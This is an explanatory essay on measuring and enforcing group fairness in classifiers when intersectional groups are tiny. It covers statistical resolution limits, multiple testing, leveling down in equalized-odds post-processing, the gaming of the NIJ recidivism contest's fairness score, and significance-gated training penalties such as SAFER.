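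Some groups are so small that no test result could reveal a disparity. If a model predicts a negative outcome for 90% of people, the chance that n randomly chosen people all receive negative predictions is 0.9^n, which falls to 2.5% only when n is about 35. Ferrara and colleagues therefore find that a group needs at least 35 members, all predicted negative, before the test can show that the model disadvantages it, and they call this minimum size a resolution limit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range below it a "no-power zone".

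The limit is lower where negative predictions are less common. In a group of ten people, the test requires nine negative predictions if half the population receives them, eight if 40% does and six if 30% does.

For the FNR, the limit applies to positive cases. Suppose the FNR for everyone else is 30%. A group would need 11 positive cases with no misses to show that its FNR is lower, since 0.7^11 is the first power of 0.7 below 2.5%. It would need only four, all missed, to show that its FNR is higher. At a 0.5% base rate, a group would need about 2,200 people to have 11 positive cases and about 800 to have four.

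Five positive cases can therefore show that the model serves Black women worse only if it misses all five. Even if their true FNR were 60%, twice that of everyone else, the model would miss all five just 8% of the time, so a non-significant result for a group with so few positive cases is very weak evidence of fairness.

Large groups have the opposite problem. The null hypothesis is a gap of exactly zero, so with enough data the test will flag differences too small to matter. Ferrara and colleagues present this sensitivity as an advantage over fixed thresholds, and it can be, but an auditor still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

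### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Fairness constraints on many groups often use a single number, the gap between the highest and lowest rates. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) notes that many standard metrics have this form and so ignore every group between the two extremes. The extreme rates also tend to come from the groups with the noisiest data.

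The effect is large. In the table below, every group has a true FNR of 30%, so the true gap is zero. The entries are the average gaps an auditor would observe.

| Number of groups | 5 positive cases per group | 100 positive cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 41 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 59 points | 14 points |

Adding groups makes the model look less fair even though it treats them all the same. With ten groups, the average observed gap exceeds a ten-point tolerance even when each group has 100 positive cases.

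In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six summary metrics they examined showed this upward bias, overstating the true differences between groups. One of the metrics was the generalized entropy index, which uses the rates of all the groups, so replacing the largest gap with a broader measure of inequality may not solve the problem. Lum and colleagues warn that inflated gaps could lead developers to sacrifice accuracy to fix disparities that don't exist. Inflated gaps could also make a model look less fair by language than by age because there are more languages than age groups.

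For one of the metrics, the variance of the rates across groups, the bias has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

An auditor can therefore estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Bootstrapping the corrected figure requires a second correction, because the original data already contain sampling noise and resampling adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated groups with the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. Nominal 95% intervals never contained zero with no correction or only the first, but contained it more than 99% of the time with both.

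Lum and colleagues also applied the corrections to real data, training a model on the Adult dataset and comparing its TPRs by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities on both, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The TPRs could therefore have been equal, though this doesn't establish that they were.

The method is limited for very sparse groups because it estimates each group's sampling variance with the Wald interval's formula, which gives zero for a group with no misses. With five positive cases, the formula gives on average only four-fifths of the true sampling variance, so the first correction would leave some upward bias. The smallest groups in the simulations with corrections had ten members. The variance across groups also doesn't identify which group the model serves badly, so an auditor has to test the groups one by one to find out.

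### Testing many groups at once

Testing each group will make some fair comparisons look unfair by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. Testing all of them at the 5% level could produce about 130 false alarms for a perfectly fair model.

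The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the resolution limit. With 2,592 groups and an FNR of 30% elsewhere, a group would need at least 33 positive cases with no misses to show a lower FNR, up from 11 for a single test. To show a higher FNR, it would need at least ten positive cases, all missed. A group with five positive cases can't show a significantly higher FNR once the audit covers 11 groups, even if all five are missed.

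In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that the right correction depends on whether an auditor wants to flag groups that a model serves badly or certify groups that it serves adequately. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they apply a stricter standard to certificates.

To decide which groups to flag, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest. To limit this rate to 10% among m groups, the auditor finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 10% × k/m, and flags the first k groups. The more real disparities there are, the less strict the p-value cutoff becomes.

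Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to COMPAS, testing the intersections of race, sex and age among 6,781 defendants. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average. The procedure ignores differences smaller than the chosen tolerance, unlike a test for a gap of exactly zero. Among Black defendants, it mainly flagged younger people, and it also flagged nearly every other group under 25. The comparison by race alone did not show how much of the disparity involved age.

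For certificates, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds on the gaps that hold for all groups at once with, say, 95% confidence. They explain why it doesn't work to bootstrap the largest estimation error across all groups and use it as each group's margin of error. Errors in tiny groups can be so erratic that the bootstrap estimates them poorly, and even an accurate margin would have to be wide enough for the smallest group, which makes it too wide to be useful for the others.

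One solution gives less weight to errors in smaller groups before finding the largest one. It then converts the result into a separate margin for each group, so smaller groups get wider margins. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and Black women, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

In the experiments, margins grew especially fast for groups that made up less than 1% of the data. Black women account for 5 of the hospital's 1,325 positive cases, or 0.4%. With the same settings, their margin would be well over 100 points, so the hospital could certify nothing about them.

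These guarantees hold for large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should have been valid 90% of the time were valid 81% to 85% of the time with 100 to 400 data points, and about 88% with 800 or more. The theory behind the flags also assumes that no group is extremely rare and that errors vary within every group. If a group has only one positive case and the model missed it, the group's FNR is 100% in every bootstrap sample that includes that person. The estimated uncertainty is then close to zero, and the procedure would flag the group because of a single patient. An auditor who uses the procedure therefore needs a minimum number of positive cases per group, or an exact binomial test for the smallest groups.

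## How a false-negative rate of zero breaks equalized odds

Five positive cases among Black women are too few to show whether the hospital's model serves them well or badly, but a constraint on the four intersectional groups still has to use those cases. The FNRs are 25% for White men, 30% for White women, 30% for Black men and 0% for Black women. The largest gap among the first three groups is 5 points, so the model just satisfies equal opportunity at a five-point tolerance. Including Black women raises the largest gap to 30 points. The model then violates equal opportunity, and therefore equalized odds, because it missed none of the five positive cases among Black women.

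This is possible because the constraint is symmetric, so a gap counts against the model whether a group's rate is unusually high or unusually low. The table shows the outcome of the four-group check for each possible result among the five Black women, and how likely that result is if their true FNR is 30%.

| Black women missed | Their FNR | Largest gap among the four groups | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
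| 0 | 0% | 30 points | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 10 points | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 15 points | 31% |
| 3 | 60% | 35 points | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | 55 points | 3% |
| 5 | 100% | 75 points | <1% |

By this measure, the model would look fairer if it had missed one or two of the women instead of finding them all. The table also shows that no result passes at a five-point tolerance. To pass, the FNR for Black women must be between 25% and 30%, but with five positive cases it can only be a multiple of 20%. With four positive cases, the model could pass by missing exactly one. If the true FNR is 30%, the model has a 53% chance of failing because it misses too few Black women and a 47% chance of failing because it misses too many. A ten-point tolerance helps only a little, since the model then passes only if it misses exactly one.

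### Ratios with a zero in them

Some fairness metrics divide one group's rate by another's instead of subtracting. A false-negative rate (FNR) of zero distorts these ratios more than it distorts differences. If the highest FNR is 30% and the lowest is 0%, dividing the highest by the lowest gives infinity, and dividing the lowest by the highest gives 0, the worst possible score. If two groups both have no misses, the ratio between them is undefined (0/0), even though their rates are identical.

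Adding a small constant to the counts of missed and found cases avoids the division by zero, but the ratio of highest to lowest FNR then depends largely on the constant chosen. Adding 1 to each count for Black women raises their FNR to 14% and gives a ratio of 2.1. Adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 3.6, and adding 0.1 gives 15.6.

Ratios of TPRs are more stable because the rates are further from zero. The lowest TPR divided by the highest is 0.93 (70%/75%) without Black women and 0.70 (70%/100%) with them. Including them still changes the result under a four-fifths rule, which American employment regulators use for selection rates and which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

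### Post-processing by changing decisions at random

A hospital that wants to pass the check has to change the model's decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to do this after training, without touching the model itself. The new decision for each person depends only on the person's group and the model's original prediction, and it can involve chance. For each group, the method chooses two probabilities: a, the chance of a positive decision for someone the model flagged, and b, the chance of a positive decision for someone it did not flag. The group's new rates are

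new TPR = a × TPR + b × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = a × FPR + b × (1 − FPR)

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Setting both to 0 flags nobody, setting both to 1 flags everyone, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 reverses every prediction. On a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, these four choices are the corners of a parallelogram, and the values in between fill it. The parallelogram contains every combination of error rates the group can have without new information about its members.

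Exact equalized odds requires one point that lies inside every group's parallelogram. Equal opportunity requires only that the groups' points be at the same height. Many solutions usually exist, including the useless ones that flag everyone or no one, so the method picks the one with the lowest expected loss, given a loss for each kind of error. The rates and the expected loss are linear in a and b, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. Each group adds two variables, so the hospital's four groups need eight.

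The hospital has to randomize because a model that makes only yes-or-no predictions can't otherwise reach the points between the corners. If the model gives risk scores, the hospital can set a different threshold for each group, and Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity then needs no randomization. But that holds only when scores vary smoothly over many people. With five Black women, raising the threshold moves their FNR from 0% to 20% and then to 40%, so the hospital would still need a random mixture of two thresholds to get an FNR between 25% and 30%.

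### Withdrawing a quarter of the decisions

Suppose the hospital applies only the equal-opportunity half of the method and allows a five-point gap. If the other groups' decisions stay the same, the FNR for Black women must rise to at least 25%. The smallest change that achieves this sets a to 0.75 for Black women, so the hospital randomly cancels follow-up care for a quarter of the Black women the model flags.

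The sample contains 25 flagged Black women, of whom 5 need care and 20 do not. On average, the change cancels 5 false alarms and 1.25 correct detections. There is a 76% chance that at least one of the 5 women who need care loses it. The change also reduces the largest expected gap on the sample from 30 points to 5, and the model passes.

The effect on future patients depends on the true FNR for Black women. If it was 30%, the model finds 70% of Black women who need care, the hospital cancels a quarter of those decisions, and the new FNR is 30% + 0.25 × 70%, or 47.5%. The groups' true FNRs were between 25% and 30%, and the correction creates a gap of 22.5 points between Black women and White men. Even if the model was unusually good for Black women, with a true FNR of 10%, their new rate would be 32.5%, higher than any other group's. The correction leaves them no worse off than White women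 and Black men only if their true FNR was below about 7%. The exact interval for their FNR was 0% to 52% before the correction and becomes 25% to 64% after it.

The withdrawal removes 5 false alarms and adds 1.25 misses, so total errors fall by 3.75, and the method's concern for accuracy does not prevent it. Because four out of five flags for Black women are false alarms, a program that minimizes errors would go further and withdraw 30% of them, the most that the tolerance allows while White men's FNR stays at 25%. This happens because the base rate is low. Flags in a rare-outcome group are often wrong even when the model is useful, so canceling them seems to do little harm.

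The hospital could instead weight the errors by how bad they are. If a missed patient is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the withdrawal does more harm than good by the hospital's own weights. The constraint may still lead the hospital to withdraw care, because the alternative is to bring the other three groups down to an FNR of 5%. If their FPRs are 10%, flagging enough additional people at random would find 290 more patients who need care but add 5,664 false alarms. A missed patient would have to be about 20 times as bad as a false alarm for this to be the better option. Lower thresholds on a risk score would find those patients with fewer false alarms, but the comparison would probably still favour taking care away from a handful of Black women.

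Hardt and colleagues argue that, as a useful side effect, equalized odds moves the burden of poor predictions from the badly served group to the decision maker, who can recover the lost accuracy by collecting better data and building a better model. That argument is reasonable when a model works badly for a minority, but here the hospital has no poor predictions to fix for the group that triggered the violation. Its test set has too few Black women who need care.

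### The leveling-down objection

The withdrawal deprives some patients of care without benefiting others, which philosophers call leveling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that fairness methods routinely level down and that doing so is rarely justified.

Their main example is a lung-cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developers first relabel some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk. This finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans, a trade most people would accept. At some point, further relabeling would produce too many false alarms, even though the system still misses more cases among Black patients. The developers can then close the gap by relabeling some White patients as low-risk. The system then satisfies equal opportunity,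 but more White patients have undiagnosed cancer and no Black patient is better off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to how developers choose models. Equal opportunity doesn't specify what the shared rate should be, so developers pick the most accurate model among those with a small enough gap. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Some of those decisions belong to the better-served group, so its performance falls while the other group's rises. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether it shrank because one group did better or because the other did worse.

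When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult census data with equal TPRs as the target, women's TPR rose and men's fell. They concede that this alone doesn't establish leveling down, because the men's loss might have been necessary for the women's gain. A second experiment, on selection rates, provides stronger evidence. Enforcing demographic parity in the standard way raised the selection rate for women and lowered it for men. Different thresholds gave women the same increase without changing the men's decisions, so the men's loss had not been necessary.

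The objection matters beyond statistics because leveling down has a history in law. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city made access equal by closing them to everyone, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such remedies give the people who complained no material benefit and also insult them, by showing that the advantaged group would rather lose the benefit than share it.

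### Evidence from four datasets

Examples show that leveling down can happen. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, looked at how often it does when the groups are intersections. They used four prediction tasks:

- CelebA: whether a person is smiling, in 202,599 photographs of faces, with groups defined by sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin.
- Twitter Hate Speech: whether an English tweet is hateful, with about 32,000 tweets and groups defined by age, race, gender and country.
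- Numeracy and Anxiety: two psychological scores predicted from a collection of 8,502 written responses, with groups defined by gender, race, age and income.

On each task, they trained an ordinary neural network and four versions with a fairness method. They averaged the results over five runs and compared the groups with the best and worst error rates. They measured fairness with differential fairness, the logarithm of the ratio of the best group's performance to the worst group's. Lower values are fairer.

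The clearest case is FairGrad, which reweights groups during training, when applied to CelebA. The best group's FPR rose from 8% to 14% and the worst group's from 36% to 39%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate, fell from 81% to 77%. The differential-fairness score still improved from 0.36 to 0.34, because the ratio between the two groups' rates of correct decisions moved slightly closer to 1. The improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, so FairGrad probably made no reliable difference to the disparity while making both groups worse off.

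Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that most methods level down, but they use the term broadly, for any method that leaves either the best or the worst group worse off than the ordinary network did. Their tables contain 32 comparisons, from four methods on four tasks for both TPR and FPR. Going by the rounded averages, 19 of them meet that definition. They divide as follows:

| Result compared with the ordinary network | Comparisons |
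|---|---|
| Neither group worse off | 13 |
| Best group worse off, worst group better off, disparity smaller | 4 |
| Disparity smaller, at least one group worse off and neither better off | 3 |
| At least one group worse off, disparity larger | 12 |

Only the third row shows leveling down in the strict sense, where the disparity shrinks through harm that helps nobody. FairGrad on CelebA is one of the three cases in that row. In the second row, the worst group gained, which many people would welcome. The last row contains the largest group of failures, in which the methods harmed someone and also increased the disparity. These results are better evidence that fairness methods are unreliable on intersectional groups than that they systematically trade welfare for equality.

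Fairness methods seemed to help less when there were more attributes. With one attribute on CelebA, the best method improved the worst group's rate by 26 percentage points over the ordinary network. With four attributes, the improvement was 3 points, and only one method beat the network. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to having fewer training examples per group. Part of the decline in the worst group's measured performance could also be due to chance, since the worst of many small groups tends to look worse than it is.

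### Alpha-intersectional fairness

Differential fairness improved for FairGrad because it compares groups only with each other. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a replacement that also counts how badly the model does for the worst group. They call it α-intersectional fairness, and its score is

α × (worst group's error rate) + (1 − α) × (relative term)

The user chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the worst group's error rate counts, and at α = 0 only the comparison between the worst and best groups counts. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.5 by default, 0.75 where errors harm some groups more than others, and 0.25 where equal treatment is the main concern.

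The idea is sensible, but the relative term has a flaw. The paper defines it as the best group's error rate divided by the worst group's, so it rises towards 1 as the groups become more equal, even though a lower score is supposed to mean a fairer model. The results in the paper's tables match the formula as printed, but its worked example, in which two models swap places at α = 0.81, is correct only if one subtracts the ratio from 1. The choice of formula affects the findings. FairGrad's score on CelebA worsened from 0.31 to 0.40, which looks as if the new metric had caught the harm that differential fairness missed, but about four-fifths of that increase came from the two groups' error rates becoming more similar.

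A group with no misses is a problem for both versions. The table gives the hospital's scores on FNR at α = 0.5.

| Relative term | Without Black women | None of five missed | One of five missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, as printed | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 1 minus the ratio | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Including Black women makes the model look much fairer under the printed formula and much less fair under the corrected one. Either way, a zero puts the relative term at one end of its range, and a single patient changes the score by about a third of a point. Only α = 1 removes the influence of the best group entirely. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes a minimum number of examples in each subgroup.

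### What egalitarians can reply

Strict egalitarians defend leveling down on the grounds that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it improves a situation in one respect even if nobody gains. Few philosophers think equality is all that matters, but a pluralist can accept that a leveled-down outcome is better in one respect because it is equal, yet worse overall because people are sicker or poorer. On this view, the objection shows only that equality must be weighed against other values.

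Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss two more practical defences of leveling down. One is that some advantages are illegitimate and too expensive to extend to everyone. American colleges that spent lavishly on men's sport could not afford the same for women, so equality required spending less on men. The other is that leveling down can put pressure on people with power. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the state's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents took this as support. A developer might hold back a model's performance for its most profitable customers until the model worked for the rest. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify leveling down, but find that people who apply fairness methods almost never give any.

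These defences also don't fit most medical predictions, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't stop the hospital from finding another's. If places in follow-up care were scarce, cancelling six Black women's places would open those places to other patients, and the hospital could at least argue about who should have them.

Even a strict egalitarian has no reason to support the withdrawal at the hospital, because that view gives weight to real inequality and the 30-point gap may not be real. If the true FNR for Black women is 30%, the withdrawal increases inequality from 5 points to 22.5. It also harms members of a group that researchers usually have in mind when they worry about intersectional unfairness, whereas in the screening example the losses fell on White patients. The usual debate over leveling down, about whether equality is worth a loss of welfare, doesn't quite apply here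 because the withdrawal would reduce both.

### Capping each group's FNR

An obvious fix is to stop counting unusually good performance as a violation. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group's TPR, or some other measure of performance, to reach a set level. A minimum TPR is equivalent to a cap on the FNR. With a cap of 30%, the hospital's model passes because no group exceeds it, and the hospital has no reason to withdraw anyone's care. Making a group worse off does not by itself help a model meet the cap, so developers have no incentive to do it unless it helps another group.

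Mittelstadt and colleagues found that, for a given degree of equality, a method that only raises rates usually loses more accuracy than a standard constraint. It must change decisions the model is more confident about. They showed their results on the training data because applying the thresholds to new people added noise. Sparse data limits this approach too. Although the dataset had tens of thousands of people, it had so few positive cases that the trade-off curve for equal opportunity contained fewer than ten points, so they illustrated the method with the true-negative rate instead.

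At the hospital, a cap on the FNR solves the problem with zero misses, but five positive cases are still too few to test reliably whether the model meets it. If the true FNR for Black women is 30%, there is a 47% chance that the model misses at least two of the five and breaks a 30% cap. Raising the cap to 40% reduces that chance to 16%, but a model with a true FNR of 60% would then pass 32% of the time, compared with 9% under the 30% cap.

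A cap causes a different kind of mistake. If the model had missed two of the five, the hospital would need to flag more Black women. Using only the yes-or-no predictions, it would have to flag a quarter of those the model had not flagged, about 244 women, to lower the expected FNR from 40% to 30%. On average, this would find half an additional patient and raise 244 false alarms. Those false alarms would be wasteful, and could be harmful where follow-up is invasive, but for most kinds of care they are better than canceling appointments for women who need them.

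Choosing the cap also requires deciding how many misses are acceptable, which a comparison between groups seems to avoid. A hospital could instead require that no group's FNR be more than five points above the overall rate. The overall rate is 26.9%, so all four groups pass, and five Black women barely affect that benchmark. If the rule instead compares each group with the best-served group, it is one-sided in name only, because Black women's 0% becomes the standard and the other three groups all fail.

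A model can satisfy a cap on the FNR by flagging everyone, which gives an FNR of zero, so false alarms must also be limited. If only false alarms are limited, a model can comply by flagging no one, and a US government contest showed that skilled modelers will exploit this.

### The recidivism forecasting contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, offered $723,000 in prizes for predicting which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again within one, two or three years. Some of the prizes rewarded racial fairness as well as accuracy. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, give the formula for these:

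score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for White people|)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for arrest, 0 for no arrest). To calculate false-positive rates, the contest counted anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 as predicted to reoffend. The judges scored men and women separately.

Entrants could bring the second factor to its maximum of 1 by never predicting a probability of 0.5 or more. Nobody then counts as a predicted reoffender, so both FPRs are zero and there is no gap to penalize. Mohler and Porter tested this on data from 18,028 people, using half for training and half for testing. Lowering every prediction above the cutoff to 0.4999 did as well as or better than including a fairness penalty in training, using separate models for each race, or optimizing directly for the contest's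 score.

Their own entry used the trick for women but not for men. In the three rounds of the fairness competition, it placed first, third and second for women and outside the top five each time for men. This fits the test results, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the men's and women's predictions also differed in other ways.

Another team, Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, report in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022) that they also limited their predictions to just under 0.5 and placed second, third and fifth in fairness categories. In the abstract of *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, they call their solution trivial.

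The trick barely reduced accuracy because the cutoff was so high. Only 30% of people were arrested in the first year, and models rarely gave anyone a probability above 0.5. In the second-year data, Circo and Wheeler's unadjusted model missed 84% of those who were arrested. In the blog post *New paper*, Wheeler estimated that capping the first-round predictions worsened the Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.002. *Challenge Accepted?*, a critique of the contest by Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), found that several winners had complained about the cutoff in their papers. With almost no false positives for either race, the penalty could show little about racial bias.

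Small numbers made capping the predictions more attractive. Circo and Wheeler had tried building the fairness penalty into training, but a model that was fair on the training data did not stay fair on new people. In their example, ten Black and ten White women are above the cutoff, and eight and six of them, respectively, are later arrested. They call this a 20-point difference in FPR, but it is a difference in the share of flags that are wrong. The FPR divides by everyone who was not arrested, so if there were 500 women of each race who were not arrested, the FPRs would be 0.4% and 0.8%. That gap would still lower the score by about 0.003, which is more than capping the predictions would. Differences between winning entries were even smaller, in many cases at the fifth or sixth decimal place, according to *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and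 colleagues, 2025). The outcomes of a few people could therefore decide where an entry placed if it tried to predict who was high-risk.

Circo and Wheeler suggest adding the penalty to the Brier score with a small weight instead of multiplying the two, which would reduce the influence of chance. But the loophole would remain, because a model that flags nobody would still have a penalty of zero. A cutoff near the 30% base rate would do more to close it, since entrants would have to distort many more predictions to stay below the cutoff.

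Requiring full equalized odds would not have helped either. A model that flags nobody has a TPR and an FPR of 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. A cap on each group's FNR would have disqualified these entries, because they missed every person who was arrested.

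## Training a model under constraints on sparse groups

In-processing builds the fairness requirement into training, so a model can learn which features help it find positive cases in a badly served group, instead of having its decisions changed at random afterwards. But training can also fit the model too closely to the particular people in the sample, as Circo and Wheeler found in the recidivism contest. This risk is greatest for groups with few positive cases.

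### Penalties on each group's gap

Many in-processing methods add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average of the squared gaps)

For equal opportunity, a gap is the difference between one group's TPR and the TPR of everyone else. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps. Small adjustments during training change a yes-or-no decision only when a score crosses the cutoff, so penalties usually use average predicted probabilities in place of TPRs. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the mutual information between predictions and group membership instead of gaps. Mutual information measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, and it is zero when they are independent.

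Suppose the hospital had used its 10,000 patients to train the model instead of testing it. If a group has m positive cases, changing the predicted probability for one of them changes the group's average by 1/m as much, so the penalty pushes on each person's score in proportion to the gap divided by m. Only 5 Black women need care, compared with 120 Black men, so at equal gaps the push on each of these women's scores would be 24 times as strong. The women's gap is also about eight times as large (27 points against 3.4), which makes the push about 190 times as strong. It lowers their scores, because the model misses none of them.

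Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data. A batch of 256 of the hospital's patients has a 12% chance of including any of the five women, so most batches contain no information about their FNR. Monnier and colleagues warn that batches must be large enough to include representative members of every subgroup.

### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set a limit on each gap instead of penalizing all gaps at a fixed rate. Their method reduces fair training to a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. For equal opportunity, each group's TPR must lie within a tolerance of the overall TPR. Each limit has a weight, which changes as training proceeds:

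1. Train a model using the current costs.
2. Measure how far each group's TPR lies outside the tolerance, and raise the weights on the violated limits. The update is exponential, so the most violated limit gains weight fastest.
3. Convert the weights into new costs for individual people, and train again.
4. After many rounds, return a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

The hospital's overall TPR is 73.1%. At a five-point tolerance, Black women are the only group outside the limits, because their TPR of 100% is too high. If w is the weight on that limit, the cost of flagging one of the five women is

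−1/10,000 + w × (1/5 − 1/1,325)

The first term is the benefit of avoiding one error among 10,000 patients. The second is the penalty for raising Black women's TPR relative to the overall TPR. Once w exceeds 0.0005, the total is positive, and the next round of training treats the woman as someone who does not need care. If White men's TPR were too high instead, w would have to exceed 0.20, 400 times as much, because the penalty would be spread over their 800 positive cases. At w = 0.005, training treats each of the five women as a patient who does not need care and gives her nine times the weight of an ordinary patient.

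Training can then satisfy the limit with a mixture of models that misses about 1.1 of the five women on average, which raises their FNR on the sample to about 22%, just inside the tolerance. Like the random withdrawal of care, this levels Black women down on the sample. Whether it also harms future patients depends on what the models learned that makes them miss those women.

### Fairness overfitting

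Fairness overfitting means fitting a constraint to chance differences in the training sample, so that it fails on new people or reduces accuracy without any benefit. For example, if two of the hospital's five women came from the same clinic, a flexible model could bring their group's FNR into range by lowering the scores of that clinic's patients. Patients at the clinic would then lose care because of a coincidence in the sample, and Black women elsewhere would be unaffected.

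*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures the effect in a simulation where the true rates are known. One large group has a TPR of 85%. Of 34 smaller groups, 24 have a TPR of 70% and ten have no disadvantage. The 12 smallest disadvantaged groups have about six positive cases each in the training data. Without a constraint, the average gap for these 12 groups was 18.5 percentage points in training and 20.0 on new people. An ordinary penalty reduced the training gap by 9.0 points but the gap on new people by only 3.7, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from fitting the sample.

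### Fitting constraints on separate data

Machine-learning developers usually detect overfitting by holding back some data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, apply the same idea to constraints. Their method trains the model on one dataset and adjusts the constraints' weights using another. The model can't memorize the people who determine whether it meets a constraint, because they are not in its training data. How well the constraints hold for new people therefore depends mainly on the number of constraints, not the model's complexity.

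Using separate data for the constraints stops a model from memorizing individuals and is sensible for groups of moderate size, but it uses up data that sparse groups don't have. If the hospital sets aside a random fifth of its patients for the constraints, there is a 33% chance that the set includes none of the five Black women who need care and a 41% chance that it includes exactly one. With one woman, the observed FNR can only be 0% or 100%. The weights would then depend on a single patient, and the model would lose one of its five examples from this group. The hospital would also need a third set of patients to test the finished model.

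### SAFER and the significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* instead proposes disregarding gaps that chance could explain. Its method, the Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer (SAFER), builds on a score called the significant excess. An auditor uses Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing to calculate a 95% interval for the gap between a group and everyone else. If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. Otherwise, the excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, so a gap with an interval from 4 to 16 points has an excess of 4. The model's certified disparity is the average excess over all groups.

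At the hospital, the intervals for all four groups contain zero. The interval for White men, from −9.6 to +0.2, comes closest to excluding it. The model's certified disparity is therefore zero, even though it failed the four-group check by 25 points.

Training needs a version of this score that changes smoothly, so SAFER replaces yes-or-no decisions with a steep curve around the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.6 counts as 0.88 of a found case and one of 0.4 counts as 0.12. Using raw probabilities instead would misstate the gap in TPR between groups. If every positive case has a probability of 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in another, the TPRs differ by 100 points, but the average probabilities differ by only 20, while the steep curve gives a gap of 76. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.7, the model finds every positive case in both groups, yet the average probabilities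 differ by 25 points, while the steep curve gives a gap of less than 2.

SAFER then uses a likelihood-ratio statistic to decide how strongly to penalize each gap:

Λ = 2 × the sum over four cells of count × ln(own rate/pooled rate)

The four cells are the found and missed positive cases inside the group and outside it. The own rate is the share found (or missed) on that side, and the pooled rate is the share for both sides together. If the two sides have equal rates, Λ is zero. In large samples, a value of √Λ above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The penalty depends on approximately

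gap × (1 − 1.96/√Λ)

when this is positive, and on almost nothing when it is negative. In this way, the statistic works as a gate that opens gradually around 1.96.

For the hospital's Black women, √Λ is 1.8 when the model misses none of the five positive cases, so the gate is nearly closed. With the paper's settings, the pull on their scores is about 5% of its full strength. The gate would open if the model missed four or five, but not three. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that when every group lies well below the threshold, the gated penalty has almost no pull on the model that training would have produced without it. SAFER also includes a small ungated penalty to keep some pressure on gaps that have shrunk to near the threshold, so this result holds only approximately for SAFER.

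### Why a Wald-based penalty goes wrong

The more familiar Wald statistic, the gap divided by its estimated standard error, would greatly overstate the evidence of a disparity here. As in the Wald interval, the estimated standard error of a rate with no misses is zero, so the statistic for the hospital's Black women is 22, even though the group has only five patients.

Training can also lower a Wald-based penalty by making the standard error larger instead of making the gap smaller. The standard error of a rate is largest near 50%. Suppose a group with 100 positive cases has an FNR of 2% and a very large comparison group has 10%. The gap of 8 points gives a Wald statistic of 5.7. If the model gets worse for both groups and their rates rise to 40% and 50%, the gap grows to 10 points, but the statistic falls to 2.0. The prediction loss would normally prevent a change this large, but smaller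 shifts in the same direction could still lower the penalty without reducing the disparity.

SAFER prevents this by holding the threshold fixed while computing each model update, then recalculating it. Within a single step, the gated part of the penalty can then fall only if the gap shrinks.

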